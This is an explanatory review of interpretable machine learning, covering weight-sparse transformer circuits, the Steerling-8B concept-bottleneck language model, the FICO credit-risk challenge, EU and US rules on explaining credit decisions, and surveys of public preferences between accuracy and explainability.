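This example uses invented numbers to show the circuit's steps. Suppose q is 1, and k is 5 at the opening quotation mark and 0 at three other tokens. The opening mark's weight is then e⁵/(e⁵ + 3), or 98%. If its type is +2 for a double mark and −2 for a single one, and the other tokens have type 0, the output is +1.96 or −1.96, respectively.

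The four main components of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of these connections. Some of the components therefore have other functions as well. Not every node kept the same meaning across all the training text.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all earlier tokens and compares the result with a threshold. With 10 tokens, one open bracket averages 0.1 and two average 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 would separate them. With 20 tokens, two brackets average only 0.1, so a nested list looks like a flat one. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that long lists would cause this mistake, and the complete model did make it, as did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence for the explanation than a low loss, because the explanation correctly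 predicted behaviour that nobody had used to find it.

Reading was still slow. Gao and colleagues spent roughly a researcher-day on each of three circuits, which they had picked because they looked simple.

### What sparsity costs

Gao and colleagues found that when a sparse and a dense model predicted the training text equally well, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero shrank the circuits but made predictions worse, so accuracy traded off against comprehensibility. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improved both, but the researchers have had difficulty preserving readability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. More training text improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

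The largest drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers. On a common chip, the units built for this perform about 989 trillion operations per second, and the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Sparse models can't use the fast units efficiently because their nonzero weights are scattered. Better engineering could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues argue that it can't close it.

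They also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one that was already trained. They trained the sparse model to match the dense one, along with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. Changing the quote type in the sparse model's activations and translating the change to the dense model made it much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. Both experiments used models with only four layers.

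### Pruned circuits that differ from the full model

In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work with new models trained on short English stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, choosing between a question mark and a full stop, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked readable, but several checks suggested that they misdescribed the models.

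Drori first invented a nonsense task, in which the correct continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, although there was no reason to expect the model to have learned this rule. A sensible version, with "he" and "she" as the continuations, needed about 10 nodes.

This can happen because pruning can remove nodes that cancel out the effects of others. Suppose four nodes add +3, +1, −3 and −1 to the score for "is". Together they contribute nothing, but a search that deletes the two negative nodes leaves +4. The pruned network then predicts "is" because of nodes whose effects cancel out in the full network.

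In another task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori searched for circuits using only prompts in which the names had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. The full model was right on 81% of prompts with two names of the same gender, so it must mostly have been matching the first name. Drori ran the search from 100 random starting points, and 77 runs reached a low enough loss. Many of those runs produced circuits that only chose the opposite of the second name's gender, which always gives the wrong answer when the genders match.

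This evidence is weaker against the original circuits, because Drori set deleted nodes to zero instead of freezing them at their average values. Drori acknowledges that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, with about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. The criticism also applies only to the search and doesn't settle whether sparse training itself helps. Gao and colleagues had already said that their circuits fall short of a stricter standard, under which a deleted node could take any of its normal values without affecting the result. In a comment on Drori's post, a researcher working on a related method recommended deleting random or deliberately difficult subsets of the other nodes, so that a circuit can't depend on one convenient combination.

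*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) avoids part of this problem by examining single weights. It tests one of OpenAI's sparse models, a sparse and a dense model from Drori's work, and a small ordinary language model as a further control. A substantial share of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in the dense models. This supports sparse training, although a person who understands each weight may still not understand what thousands of them do together.

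### Steerling-8B and its named concepts

Guide Labs released Steerling-8B in February 2026. In its announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), the company called it the first interpretable model that can trace any token to its input, to human concepts and to training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model works.

The model has 8 billion parameters and generates text by filling in blanks, in blocks of 64 tokens. Its training on blanks makes it easier to measure how much an input word matters. Replacing the word with a blank produces a kind of input that was common in the model's training, whereas ordinary language models are not trained on text with missing words.

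The readable part comes at the end. A language model's last layer produces a list of numbers h, from which a simple calculation gives every possible token a score. Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

$$h=\sum_i k_iK_i+\sum_j u_jU_j+\varepsilon$$

Each K is the direction of a named concept, such as a medical topic or a formal tone, and k is its strength between 0 and 1. Each U is the direction of an unnamed concept that the model developed by itself, with strength u. The model has about three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones. The remainder ε is whatever the concepts don't capture. Because the final calculation is linear, a token's score is the sum of a contribution from each concept and one from the remainder. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to each token.

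Training rewarded the model for predicting text and for matching the concept labels. It also pushed the unnamed concepts to reconstruct the information the named ones missed, without duplicating them.

Everything before this last step is an ordinary transformer. The concept module makes up only about 4% of the parameters, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim that the whole model is understandable. A reader can see that the concept "medicine" raised a word's score, but not how the earlier layers recognised the text as medical.

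### Concept labels as curation

Existing lists of concepts were unsuitable. One had 40,000 entries, but they were single words, which can't capture broader ideas, and others covered only narrow tasks. Madsen and colleagues therefore built their own list, called Atlas:

1. Split 6.6 million sample documents into 44 million short passages.
2. Have a language model tag each passage. This produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct.
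3. Group similar tags into 80,000 clusters, and discard about 17,000 that the same language model rated as incoherent.
4. Have that model name the remaining clusters, and merge near-duplicates.
5. Train a smaller model on 2.3 million of the passages and use it to label the whole training corpus, about 11 billion passages.

The corpus for the main training run contained 1.24 trillion tokens. Most came from filtered web pages and from questions and answers that a language model had written from such pages. The rest included scientific papers, mathematics and code. A second stage used a further 150 billion tokens, with a larger share of mathematics and code.

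Another language model rated how well the labels fitted their passages, on a scale from 1 to 5. The original tags averaged 3.62, the merged concepts 3.50 and the smaller model's labels 2.94. Steerling-8B learned from the smaller model's labels, the least accurate of the three. People who rated a small sample gave scores about 0.4 points higher.

Missing labels cause a different problem. In an earlier post, Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, the company describes a concept without a label as unknown, not absent. But for each of the n concepts, the published training loss compares a label y with the model's estimate p that the concept appears in the passage:

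$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{n}\big[y_c\log p_c+(1-y_c)\log(1-p_c)\big]$$

If the label is missing, y is 0 and the loss falls as p approaches 0. The model therefore learns to predict that a concept is absent wherever the labelling model failed to label it.

Madsen and colleagues also showed nine human annotators only the words most typical of a concept's passages. The annotators judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of 303 responses and that they did not in 17%, with the rest borderline. For 34 of the concepts, annotators then rated possible names without knowing who had written them. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other annotators and 2.72 or less for names of similar but wrong concepts. The Atlas names are therefore good where anyone has checked them, but that is only 34 of 33,732. The study also doesn't show whether a direction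 inside Steerling-8B means what its name suggests.

### Benchmark scores and the cost of readability

Madsen and colleagues compared the model with six open models of similar size on seven benchmarks. The table shows each model's average score and its scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Average of seven | MMLU | GSM8K |
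|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 46.4 | 44.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 45.9 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 48.2 | 17.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 65.4 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 64.3 | 46.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 63.7 | 67.5 |

The other six models average 57.8, so Steerling-8B's average is about 11% lower. The gap was wider after further training to follow instructions. On a different set of six benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6, which is 26% below the average of 45.4 for five of these models.

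These gaps don't measure how much accuracy is lost by making a model readable, because the other developers used 2 to 16 times as much computation and different data. Their scores also come mostly from their own reports, and the test methods may differ. Some of Steerling-8B's weakness came from a mistake unrelated to its concepts. Late in the main run, the training blanked out too much of the text, and the MMLU score fell by about a quarter before the second stage restored it.

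A better comparison uses small models trained on the same data with and without the concept module. Madsen and colleagues trained many of these, with computing budgets that varied about a thousandfold, and concluded that the module causes a small, fixed shift in how performance improves with computation. Loss falls slightly faster in the concept models, but they suspect this is an artefact, because the concept library makes up about 89% of the smallest model's parameters and worsens its performance. If they are right, the curves are weak evidence of how much the module reduces performance at 8 billion parameters. Training an otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model without the module would measure this directly.

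### Ways around the named concepts

In the same post, Guide Labs states that "every prediction must go through concepts". But the model in the paper also has the remainder ε, which Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* lists as one of three pathways. In a small-scale comparison, removing the remainder forced all information through the concepts but reduced capability so much that Madsen and colleagues kept it. This is the clearest sign in their work that full readability reduces capability, though they don't quantify the loss when explaining the decision.

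The remainder equals h minus the two concept parts, so the three parts always add up to h, and the finished model's scores are the same as if h had not been split. Madsen and colleagues rightly call the split exact, but any other way of dividing h would be exact too. Exactness therefore doesn't show whether training moved the important information into the concepts, which is what matters. To encourage that shift, the researchers randomly switched off the remainder during training, 10% of the time at first and later 30%.

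Their measure of success, called concept contribution, adds up the sizes of the named and unnamed contributions to a token's score and divides by the total including the remainder. Steerling-8B reached 87.6% after the second stage. This figure can describe very different models, as three invented predictions show:

| Prediction | Named | Unnamed | Remainder | Token's score | Concept contribution |
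|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly named concepts | 5 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 87.5% |
| Mostly unnamed concepts | 0.5 | 6.5 | 1 | 8 | 87.5% |
| Concepts that cancel out | 4 | −3 | 1 | 2 | 87.5% |

A person could follow the prediction based mostly on named concepts but would learn little from the one based on unnamed concepts. Where the concepts cancel each other out, the remainder makes up half of the final score despite its small share.

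A named concept can also carry information that its name doesn't describe. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. Its contribution to the score would be correct, but the name would describe only part of the information behind it. To discourage this, they replaced the model's own concept strengths with the labels during much of the training. They phased this out in the second stage because no labels are available when people use the model.

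In the reported test of concept detection, Steerling-8B's loss on the labels was only 0.002. This result is hard to interpret because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given passage. The labelling model assigned about eight per passage in its own test. A rule that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would have a loss of about 0.0022, which also rounds to 0.002.

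Steering, in which a user adds a concept's direction to the model's activations, tests whether concepts affect the output. A language model scored the text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and again for quality. After the main training run, steering scored 1.07 for presence and 0.97 for quality, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly Madsen and colleagues added them. The researchers attributed this to a lack of training on steering and included steering examples in the second stage of training, after which the scores rose to 1.25 and 1.06.

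The directions can therefore influence the text. But steering changes several layers of the network, so it doesn't show how much the named concepts matter when nobody intervenes. A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises this doubt, warning that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts have no real effect on its decisions. A more direct test would be to delete the unnamed concepts and the remainder and measure how many predictions stay the same. Outside researchers could run this test on the released model, though nobody seems to have independently replicated Steerling-8B so far.

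### Does a training constraint settle the explanation?

Madsen and colleagues argue more generally for building readability into training. Equally accurate models can work differently inside (the Rashomon effect). Even a faithful post-hoc explanation therefore describes only the model that one training run happened to produce, and any edit based on it is equally arbitrary. Their solution is to fix, before training starts, the list of concepts, the blank that represents a missing word, and the rule that contributions add up. Explanations of predictions must then use the same terms in every run.

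This is an advantage over autoencoders, which can learn different features each time they are trained. Two versions of Steerling-8B would both have a contribution for "medicine", so anyone could compare them. But in one version "medicine" might add 2 to a word's score and "chemistry" 1, while in the other the amounts are reversed, and both would predict the same word. The pneumonia model had this problem with asthma and wheezing, and a list of 33,732 concepts contains far more overlaps. The unnamed concepts have no fixed meaning before training, so they could vary as much as autoencoder features do. Training the model several times and comparing the contributions would show how much the constraint reduces this variation.

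Sparse training does not guarantee a single explanation of how a model works. Drori ran 100 searches on the same trained model and found circuits that behaved in opposite ways on new prompts.

### Distance from frontier models

Both kinds of model are far smaller than the leading models of late 2026. Leading developers generally don't publish their models' sizes, but training computation allows a rough comparison. Training Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10²² operations. Training the leading models almost certainly took more than 10²⁵, over 130 times as many. Above that threshold, the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

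Steerling-8B has hundreds of times more parameters than the sparse models have nonzero weights. If sparse models continued to need 100 to 1,000 times the computation of dense ones, matching a dense model trained on Steerling-8B's budget would take between 7.6 × 10²⁴ and 7.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Gao and colleagues therefore rule out building frontier models this way. They hope to reach the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020, or to explain only narrow behaviours of larger models, such as deception. In a comment on leogao's 2025 forum summary of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to circuits for a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than a few neurons. Gao and colleagues concede that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

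Computation is a much smaller obstacle for named concepts. Madsen and colleagues estimate that the concept module would make up less than 1% of a frontier model's parameters. Labelling the text also takes relatively little computation. By a standard approximation, running the 0.6-billion-parameter labelling model over 1.5 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, or 2% of the computation used to train Steerling-8B.

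The quality and coverage of the labels are harder to scale. Only eight labels concern AI alignment, so most of what a safety inspector would want to examine has no name in the model. A more capable model would presumably draw distinctions that the labels don't cover, and these would end up in the unnamed concepts or the remainder. Concept contribution rose with computation in the small models, but it would have risen just as much if all the additional information had gone into unnamed concepts.

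## Credit scores and the explanation the law requires

Named concepts and circuits mainly help researchers. In consumer credit, rejected applicants need the explanation, and both US and EU law give them a right to one. Credit records are tabular data, on which additive models are usually almost as accurate as boosted trees, so lenders could often use a readable model.

### The FICO challenge and its data

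In 2018, the Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), the company behind the best-known US credit score, published a dataset and invited researchers to build an explainable model of default risk. FICO's own data scientists judged the explanations. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, note that the guidelines didn't require a model that people could read, and that FICO might prefer to keep its model a "secret sauce". Their team, based mainly at Duke University and including Rudin, entered a readable model anyway. Most entrants trained a black box and explained it afterwards, according to the team's longer account (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021, *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*).

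The dataset has about 10,000 rows, each for a line of credit secured on the borrower's home. Customers requested between $5,000 and $150,000, according to Hugging Face's *HELOC* page. The 23 features come from credit reports and include the average age of the borrower's accounts and an "external risk estimate", which combines other risk markers into one number. The outcome is whether the borrower fell at least 90 days behind on payments in the first 24 months.

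About half of the borrowers defaulted. Chen and colleagues describe them as a group pre-screened for risk, but FICO did not publish the screening rule, so a predicted risk can't be applied to ordinary applicants. Suppose FICO had started from a population in which 5% default, kept every defaulter and added an equal number of other borrowers at random. A predicted risk of 95.2%, or odds of about 20 to 1, would then correspond to odds of 20 × 5/95 in the full population, or a risk of only 51%.

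Three codes mark missing values. The code −9 means no credit bureau record, −8 means no usable accounts or inquiries, and −7 means a condition was not met, for example because the borrower had never been late. If the codes are left in as ordinary numbers, the column for months since the last late payment becomes misleading. Because −7 is lower than 0, borrowers who have never been late look as if they had been late more recently than anyone else. OpenML, a site for sharing datasets, offers a cleaned copy that removes the rows containing only −9 and turns all three codes into plain missing values. This prevents the error but makes "never late" look the same as "no record".

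### How the two-layer model works

The Duke team's model gives each code its own score and calculates the risk in two stages:

1. Divide each feature into a few ranges, and give each range a number of points. An external risk estimate below 64 scores +1.799, for example, while 81 or more scores −1.094. A missing estimate coded −9 scores +1.094.
2. Where FICO asked for it, force the points to move in one direction only, so that a better external estimate can never raise the predicted risk.
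3. Sort the 23 features into ten groups, called subscales, such as delinquency (late payments) and length of credit history. Add up the points in each subscale and convert the total into a risk of default.
4. Multiply each subscale's risk by a weight, add up the results and convert the sum into the final risk.

In symbols, with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and f for a feature's points, subscale k and the final model calculate

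$$r_k=\sigma\Big(b_k+\sum_{p\in k}f_p(x_p)\Big),\qquad r=\sigma\Big(b+\sum_{k=1}^{10}\alpha_k r_k\Big)$$

where no weight α can be negative. An applicant with an external estimate below 64 gets a subscale risk of 81.9%, which a loan officer can read as the risk based on that feature alone.

The table shows AUCs from ten-fold cross-validation. Chen and colleagues tested the other models twice, once with the same ranges as inputs and once with the original features.

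| Model | With ranges | Original features |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | 0.806 | – |
| Single-layer additive model | 0.805 | – |
| Logistic regression | 0.801 | 0.771 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.800 | 0.782 |
| Neural network with two layers | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| Single decision tree | 0.771 | 0.757 |
| Random forest | 0.757 | 0.744 |

Preparing the inputs made more difference than choosing between the leading models. This preparation raised the AUC of the neural network by 0.05 and of boosted trees by 0.018, while the top five models with ranges are within 0.006 of each other. Some of the improvement may come from handling the missing-value codes properly.

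The black boxes may have been poorly tuned, though. A random forest normally beats a single tree, but here it did worse with both kinds of input. The results support the claim that the readable model lost little or no accuracy on this dataset, although a better-tuned black box might have been slightly more accurate.

Readable models can also differ in how well they suit lending. Another entry, by Dash and colleagues, was a short yes-or-no rule. Chen and colleagues report an accuracy of 71.1% for it, against 73.8% for their own model, and an AUC of 0.621. They argue correctly that a yes-or-no rule can't rank applicants by risk, but the AUC they report looks too low. For a yes-or-no rule, the AUC is the average of its accuracy on defaulters and its accuracy on everyone else. Since the two groups are about equal in size, it should be close to 0.71.

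### One applicant's reasons

The team's demonstration applicant, "Demo 1", has a predicted risk of 95.2%, so a lender using the model would presumably refuse. The model ranks the subscales by their contributions αₖrₖ. Delinquency contributes 1.973 and length of credit history 1.947. The program then picks the two conditions with the most points in each of these subscales, which gives four reasons:

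1. The code for the applicant's worst delinquency in the past 12 months is 6 or lower.
2. At most 95% of the applicant's accounts have never been late.
3. The accounts are 48 months old or less on average.
4. The accounts are 69 months old or less on average.

All four factors are part of the calculation, but they are less informative than they look. The fourth follows from the third, and the applicant would need FICO's codebook to understand the first. Points from different subscales aren't directly comparable, because each subscale converts its own total into a risk. A strong factor in the third-ranked subscale can't appear in the list.

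The applicant also can't learn from the list what would change the decision. A risk of 95.2% corresponds to log odds of 2.99. The two leading subscales contribute 3.92 of that, so the constant and the other eight subscales add up to −0.93. If the applicant's delinquency risk were halved, the log odds would fall by 0.99 to 2.00, which is still a risk of 88%. Halving the risk from credit history as well would only lower the risk to 74%.

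FICO gave the team its Recognition Award, which is evidence that industry experts found the approach useful. The judges were not loan applicants, so the award doesn't show that someone like "Demo 1" would understand the reasons.

### Nobody knows how refused applicants would have repaid

The outcome in the FICO data starts from the day the account opened, so it exists only for people who received credit. A lender wants to know the risk for everyone who applies. For applicants with the same credit report x, that risk is

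$$P(\text{default}\mid x)=P(\text{granted}\mid x)\,P(\text{default}\mid x,\text{granted})+P(\text{refused}\mid x)\,P(\text{default}\mid x,\text{refused})$$

and lending records contain no information about the last factor. If past decisions depended only on x, the two default rates would be equal and the gap would do no harm wherever some applicants had received credit. But loan officers may also have looked at things that the table leaves out.

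In a hypothetical example, 1,000 loan applicants have identical credit reports. An officer checks their payslips and lends only to the 200 with steady jobs, 10% of whom default. Of the 800 refused, 40% would have defaulted. The true default rate for the whole group is (20 + 320)/1,000, or 34%, but a model trained on the lender's records predicts a 10% default rate. If the lender dropped the payslip check and approved everyone, it would expect 100 defaults and get 340. Without assumptions about the refused applicants, the lender can tell from its records only that the true rate is between 2% (if none of them would default) and 82% (if all of them would).

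The error can also go the other way. If a lender has always refused people whose accounts are less than two years old on average, the model has no data on how they repay, so their points are based on somewhat older accounts or guessed. Some of them might be excellent customers, but as long as the model keeps refusing them, there will be no repayment records to show that it was wrong.

The model can have an excellent test score despite this problem, because the held-out cases are also borrowers. Its curves can also look sensible. The pneumonia records had a similar gap, since nobody knew how the hospital patients would have fared at home. A random trial is easier to justify in lending, because its main cost is money. If the lender approved 100 of the 800 refused applicants at random, it could estimate the group's default rate with a standard error of about five percentage points. It could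 also ask a credit bureau how refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders, though those who found another lender may not be typical.

### A refused phone contract

The leading EU case on explaining a credit score began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract for €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment, but the agency objected that this was a trade secret. An Austrian court ruled against the agency in 2019, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already explained enough. CK challenged that decision in a Vienna court, which referred the matter to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

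The agency gave CK incomplete and misleading information. According to the CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score that indicated very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal had reached the opposite result. The Vienna court's expert wanted the agency to disclose CK's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule over about a year, so that CK could check the formula.

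The CJEU decided the case under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. People subject to a solely automated decision with serious effects have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court read this as a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The right exists so that they can express their own view and contest the decision.

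The explanation must therefore be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because an ordinary person couldn't learn from either why the decision went against them. But a company must explain even a complicated model. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. It also held that the agency must explain why the assessment used for the refusal differed from the score it had sent to CK.

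Under the judgment, people must be able to understand which of their data the company used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", but the release isn't binding.

The court ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. An Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret is therefore incompatible with EU law.

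The CJEU interprets the law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute. In March 2025, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial services to make credit scorers aware of the ruling.

### Reasons that can only be approximated

The court did not discuss models whose reasons can only be approximated. A company using the Duke model can summarise the calculation and still report principles that it "actually applied". With a black box, it might instead rely on feature attributions, but two attribution methods can give different reasons for the same refusal. The court did not specify how closely such reasons must match the model, or who has to check.

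Chen and colleagues' rule summaries are a borderline case. According to one, the model predicts high risk for all 700 people in the dataset who have an external estimate of at most 63 and owe at least 73% of their credit limits. The summary is correct and easy to understand, but it describes a pattern in the predictions, not the procedure that produced them. It also doesn't mean that all 700 people defaulted, although a refused applicant could easily read it that way.

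The court's suggestion works even for a black box, because a company can change one value in an applicant's record, run the model again and see whether the result changes, without any approximation. But many different changes would usually alter the result, and the company chooses which to report. If a model refuses anyone with both a recent late payment and a short credit history, an applicant with both could truthfully be told either "you would have been accepted without the late payment" or "you would have been accepted with a longer history". Neither statement shows that the model combines the two factors. A national court could still find one of these statements sufficient, because the CJEU left that assessment to national courts.

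Under the trade-secret procedure, an authority with access to the model could test whether the approximate reasons given to customers predict how the model's output changes when their data change. For a simple points model, it could do much of this testing with a calculator.

### US notices and the choice of comparison

Since the 1970s, US law has required lenders to give reasons for denying credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that turns down a consumer generally has 30 days to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. According to the official commentary, the reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, and giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. But the lender needn't explain how a factor counted against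 the applicant, so it can cite "length of residence" without saying that it was too short.

The commentary also lets lenders choose among several methods for selecting the reasons, and the choice can change which reasons they select. One method is to find the factors on which the applicant did worst compared with people who only just passed. In the example below, the first two contributions for "Demo 1" are published and the other numbers are invented. Higher values mean more risk.

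| Subscale | "Demo 1" | Average applicant who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 1.97 | 0.90 | 1.07 |
| Length of credit history | 1.95 | 1.50 | 0.45 |
| External risk estimate | 1.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The second reason is length of credit history if reasons are ranked by contribution, but the external risk estimate if they are ranked by the difference. The reasons a refused applicant receives therefore depend on the ranking method, even when the model is perfectly readable.

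### What each rule covers in December 2026

The EU's AI Act would add duties for credit scoring, which it classes as high-risk except when the purpose is to detect fraud. Article 10 requires developers to document where the data came from and how they prepared them, look for biases and gaps, and use data that are sufficiently representative of the people the system will assess. Of all these rules, that last duty comes closest to addressing the problem of refused applicants, since a score assesses everyone who applies and not only those who get credit. Article 13 requires that the model and its instructions allow the lender to interpret the output and use it properly.

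Article 86 entitles people to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page. Unlike the GDPR right in CK's case, it also covers decisions that are only partly automated, so it could help someone refused a loan by an officer who had considered a score among other things. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

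Articles 10 and 13 were due to apply from August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay, and Euronews (2025) listed loan assessments among the uses affected. The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), moved the date for credit scoring to 2 December 2027.

| Rule | Concerns | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as interpreted in CK's case | Explanation, and the applicant's own data | In force |
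| AI Act, Article 10 | Training and test data | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Model and instructions | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation | Formally applicable since 2 August 2026, but probably without effect yet |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Explanation, and which inputs a model may use | In force |

Article 86 is outside the postponed part of the act, and FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general starting date did not move. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those are in the postponed part. The amended act also exempts high-risk systems already in use before December 2027 until their design changes significantly. Read literally, Article 86 does not yet require any lender to give an explanation. A lender that refits its score every year will need to know whether new weights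 count as a significant change in design.

The new Article 4a, which took effect in summer 2026, lets developers and users of AI systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It does not require them to check for bias.

For now, the rules in the table mostly let applicants challenge the explanation or correct their own records. The GDPR gives CK a right to check that her address and date of birth are correct, but not to find out whether people like her were missing from the training data. Regulation B sets standards for the data behind a credit score only if the score uses the applicant's age. A lender could therefore give every refused applicant prompt, accurate and readable reasons from a model trained without any data on how people like them repay.

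## Experiments on when people accept a model and its explanation

The law gives refused borrowers a right to an explanation. Separately, researchers have asked mainly members of the public whether they would accept less accurate decisions in return for explanations. They have also studied whether explanations help lay people and doctors tell good decisions from bad ones.

### What two citizens' juries chose

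*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two citizens' juries held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. In a citizens' jury, ordinary people hear expert witnesses, discuss a policy question and vote. These two juries considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if this made the decisions less accurate. Each lasted five days and had 18 members, whom the organisers picked to resemble the English population.

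The jurors chose between three systems:

- **System A** was a rule-based expert system. It was less accurate than human experts, but people could trace its reasoning from start to end.
- **System B** was a random forest. It was as accurate as human experts and could show which factors mattered, but not how.
- **System C** used deep learning. It was more accurate than human experts and gave no explanation.

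The organisers set the accuracy levels to make the choices clear, not to match real systems. The table shows how the 36 jurors voted in each of four scenarios, and how many said it was very or fairly important for a person to receive an explanation.

| Scenario | System A | System B | System C | Explanation important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Kidney transplants | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
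| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

In the two medical scenarios, jurors thought an explanation mattered little compared with a correct diagnosis or a kidney that the body wouldn't reject. One group compared a matched kidney to a lottery win, where you only need to know that you have won. In recruitment, jurors doubted that there was one best candidate, and they wanted rejected applicants to learn how to improve. In criminal justice, they hoped an explanation would help offenders change, and some doubted that software could predict reoffending at all.

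Jurors also questioned the data. They considered the records in recruitment and criminal justice more subjective than medical ones, so a high accuracy score meant less to them there. They noticed that even the kidney transplant data record outcomes only for patients well enough for a transplant, so the data contain little information about sicker patients who might still benefit. Credit scoring data have the same gap for refused applicants.

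The large majorities in the medical scenarios are hard to dismiss, but the contrast with the other two scenarios is less certain. The medical witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker for stroke patients, while the other witnesses were recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use such systems rather than be subject to them. The 36 votes are also not independent, since the members of each jury spent days talking to each other. On recruitment, the Manchester jury split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose System B.

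The jurors also had to take the stated accuracy as true. Someone who gave up an explanation to get the accuracy that the COVID-19 models showed in their original tests would have received much less accuracy at a new hospital.

### How the question changes the answer

In a survey of 170 physicians that van der Veer and colleagues cite, 88% preferred explainable AI, but they didn't have to give up any accuracy for it. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) asked people about interpretability both with and without that trade-off in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, which reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and UK.

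Participants first rated how important an explanation was for 20 uses of AI, assuming the AI was accurate. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating was 3.7 in representative samples from both countries. In an earlier sample, the median was 5 for parole decisions and 2 for organising photos. Ratings did not differ significantly between AI that decided by itself and AI that only advised a person.

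An experiment then varied the situation in which people rated the importance of an explanation. Ratings rose by 0.85 points when the decision had higher stakes and by 0.49 when it involved a scarce resource, such as a vaccine. Another group rated the importance of explanations for models with accuracies from 60% to 90%. The average rating stayed above 3.7 at every level, though it was slightly lower for the more accurate models.

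People answered differently when they had to trade accuracy for explainability. They moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. The average answer favoured accuracy, both among 112 people and in a representative US sample of 1,344. High stakes and scarcity pushed people further towards accuracy, although both had made explanations seem more important when people didn't have to give up accuracy.

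This preference was modest. The average answer, calculated from the published test statistics, was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so many answers must have favoured explanation. Stakes and scarcity had very small effects in the larger sample. The slider's ends are also unrealistic, because nobody would want a model that is never right. Nussberger and colleagues add that their definition of accuracy emphasised mistakes, which may have made accuracy look more valuable.

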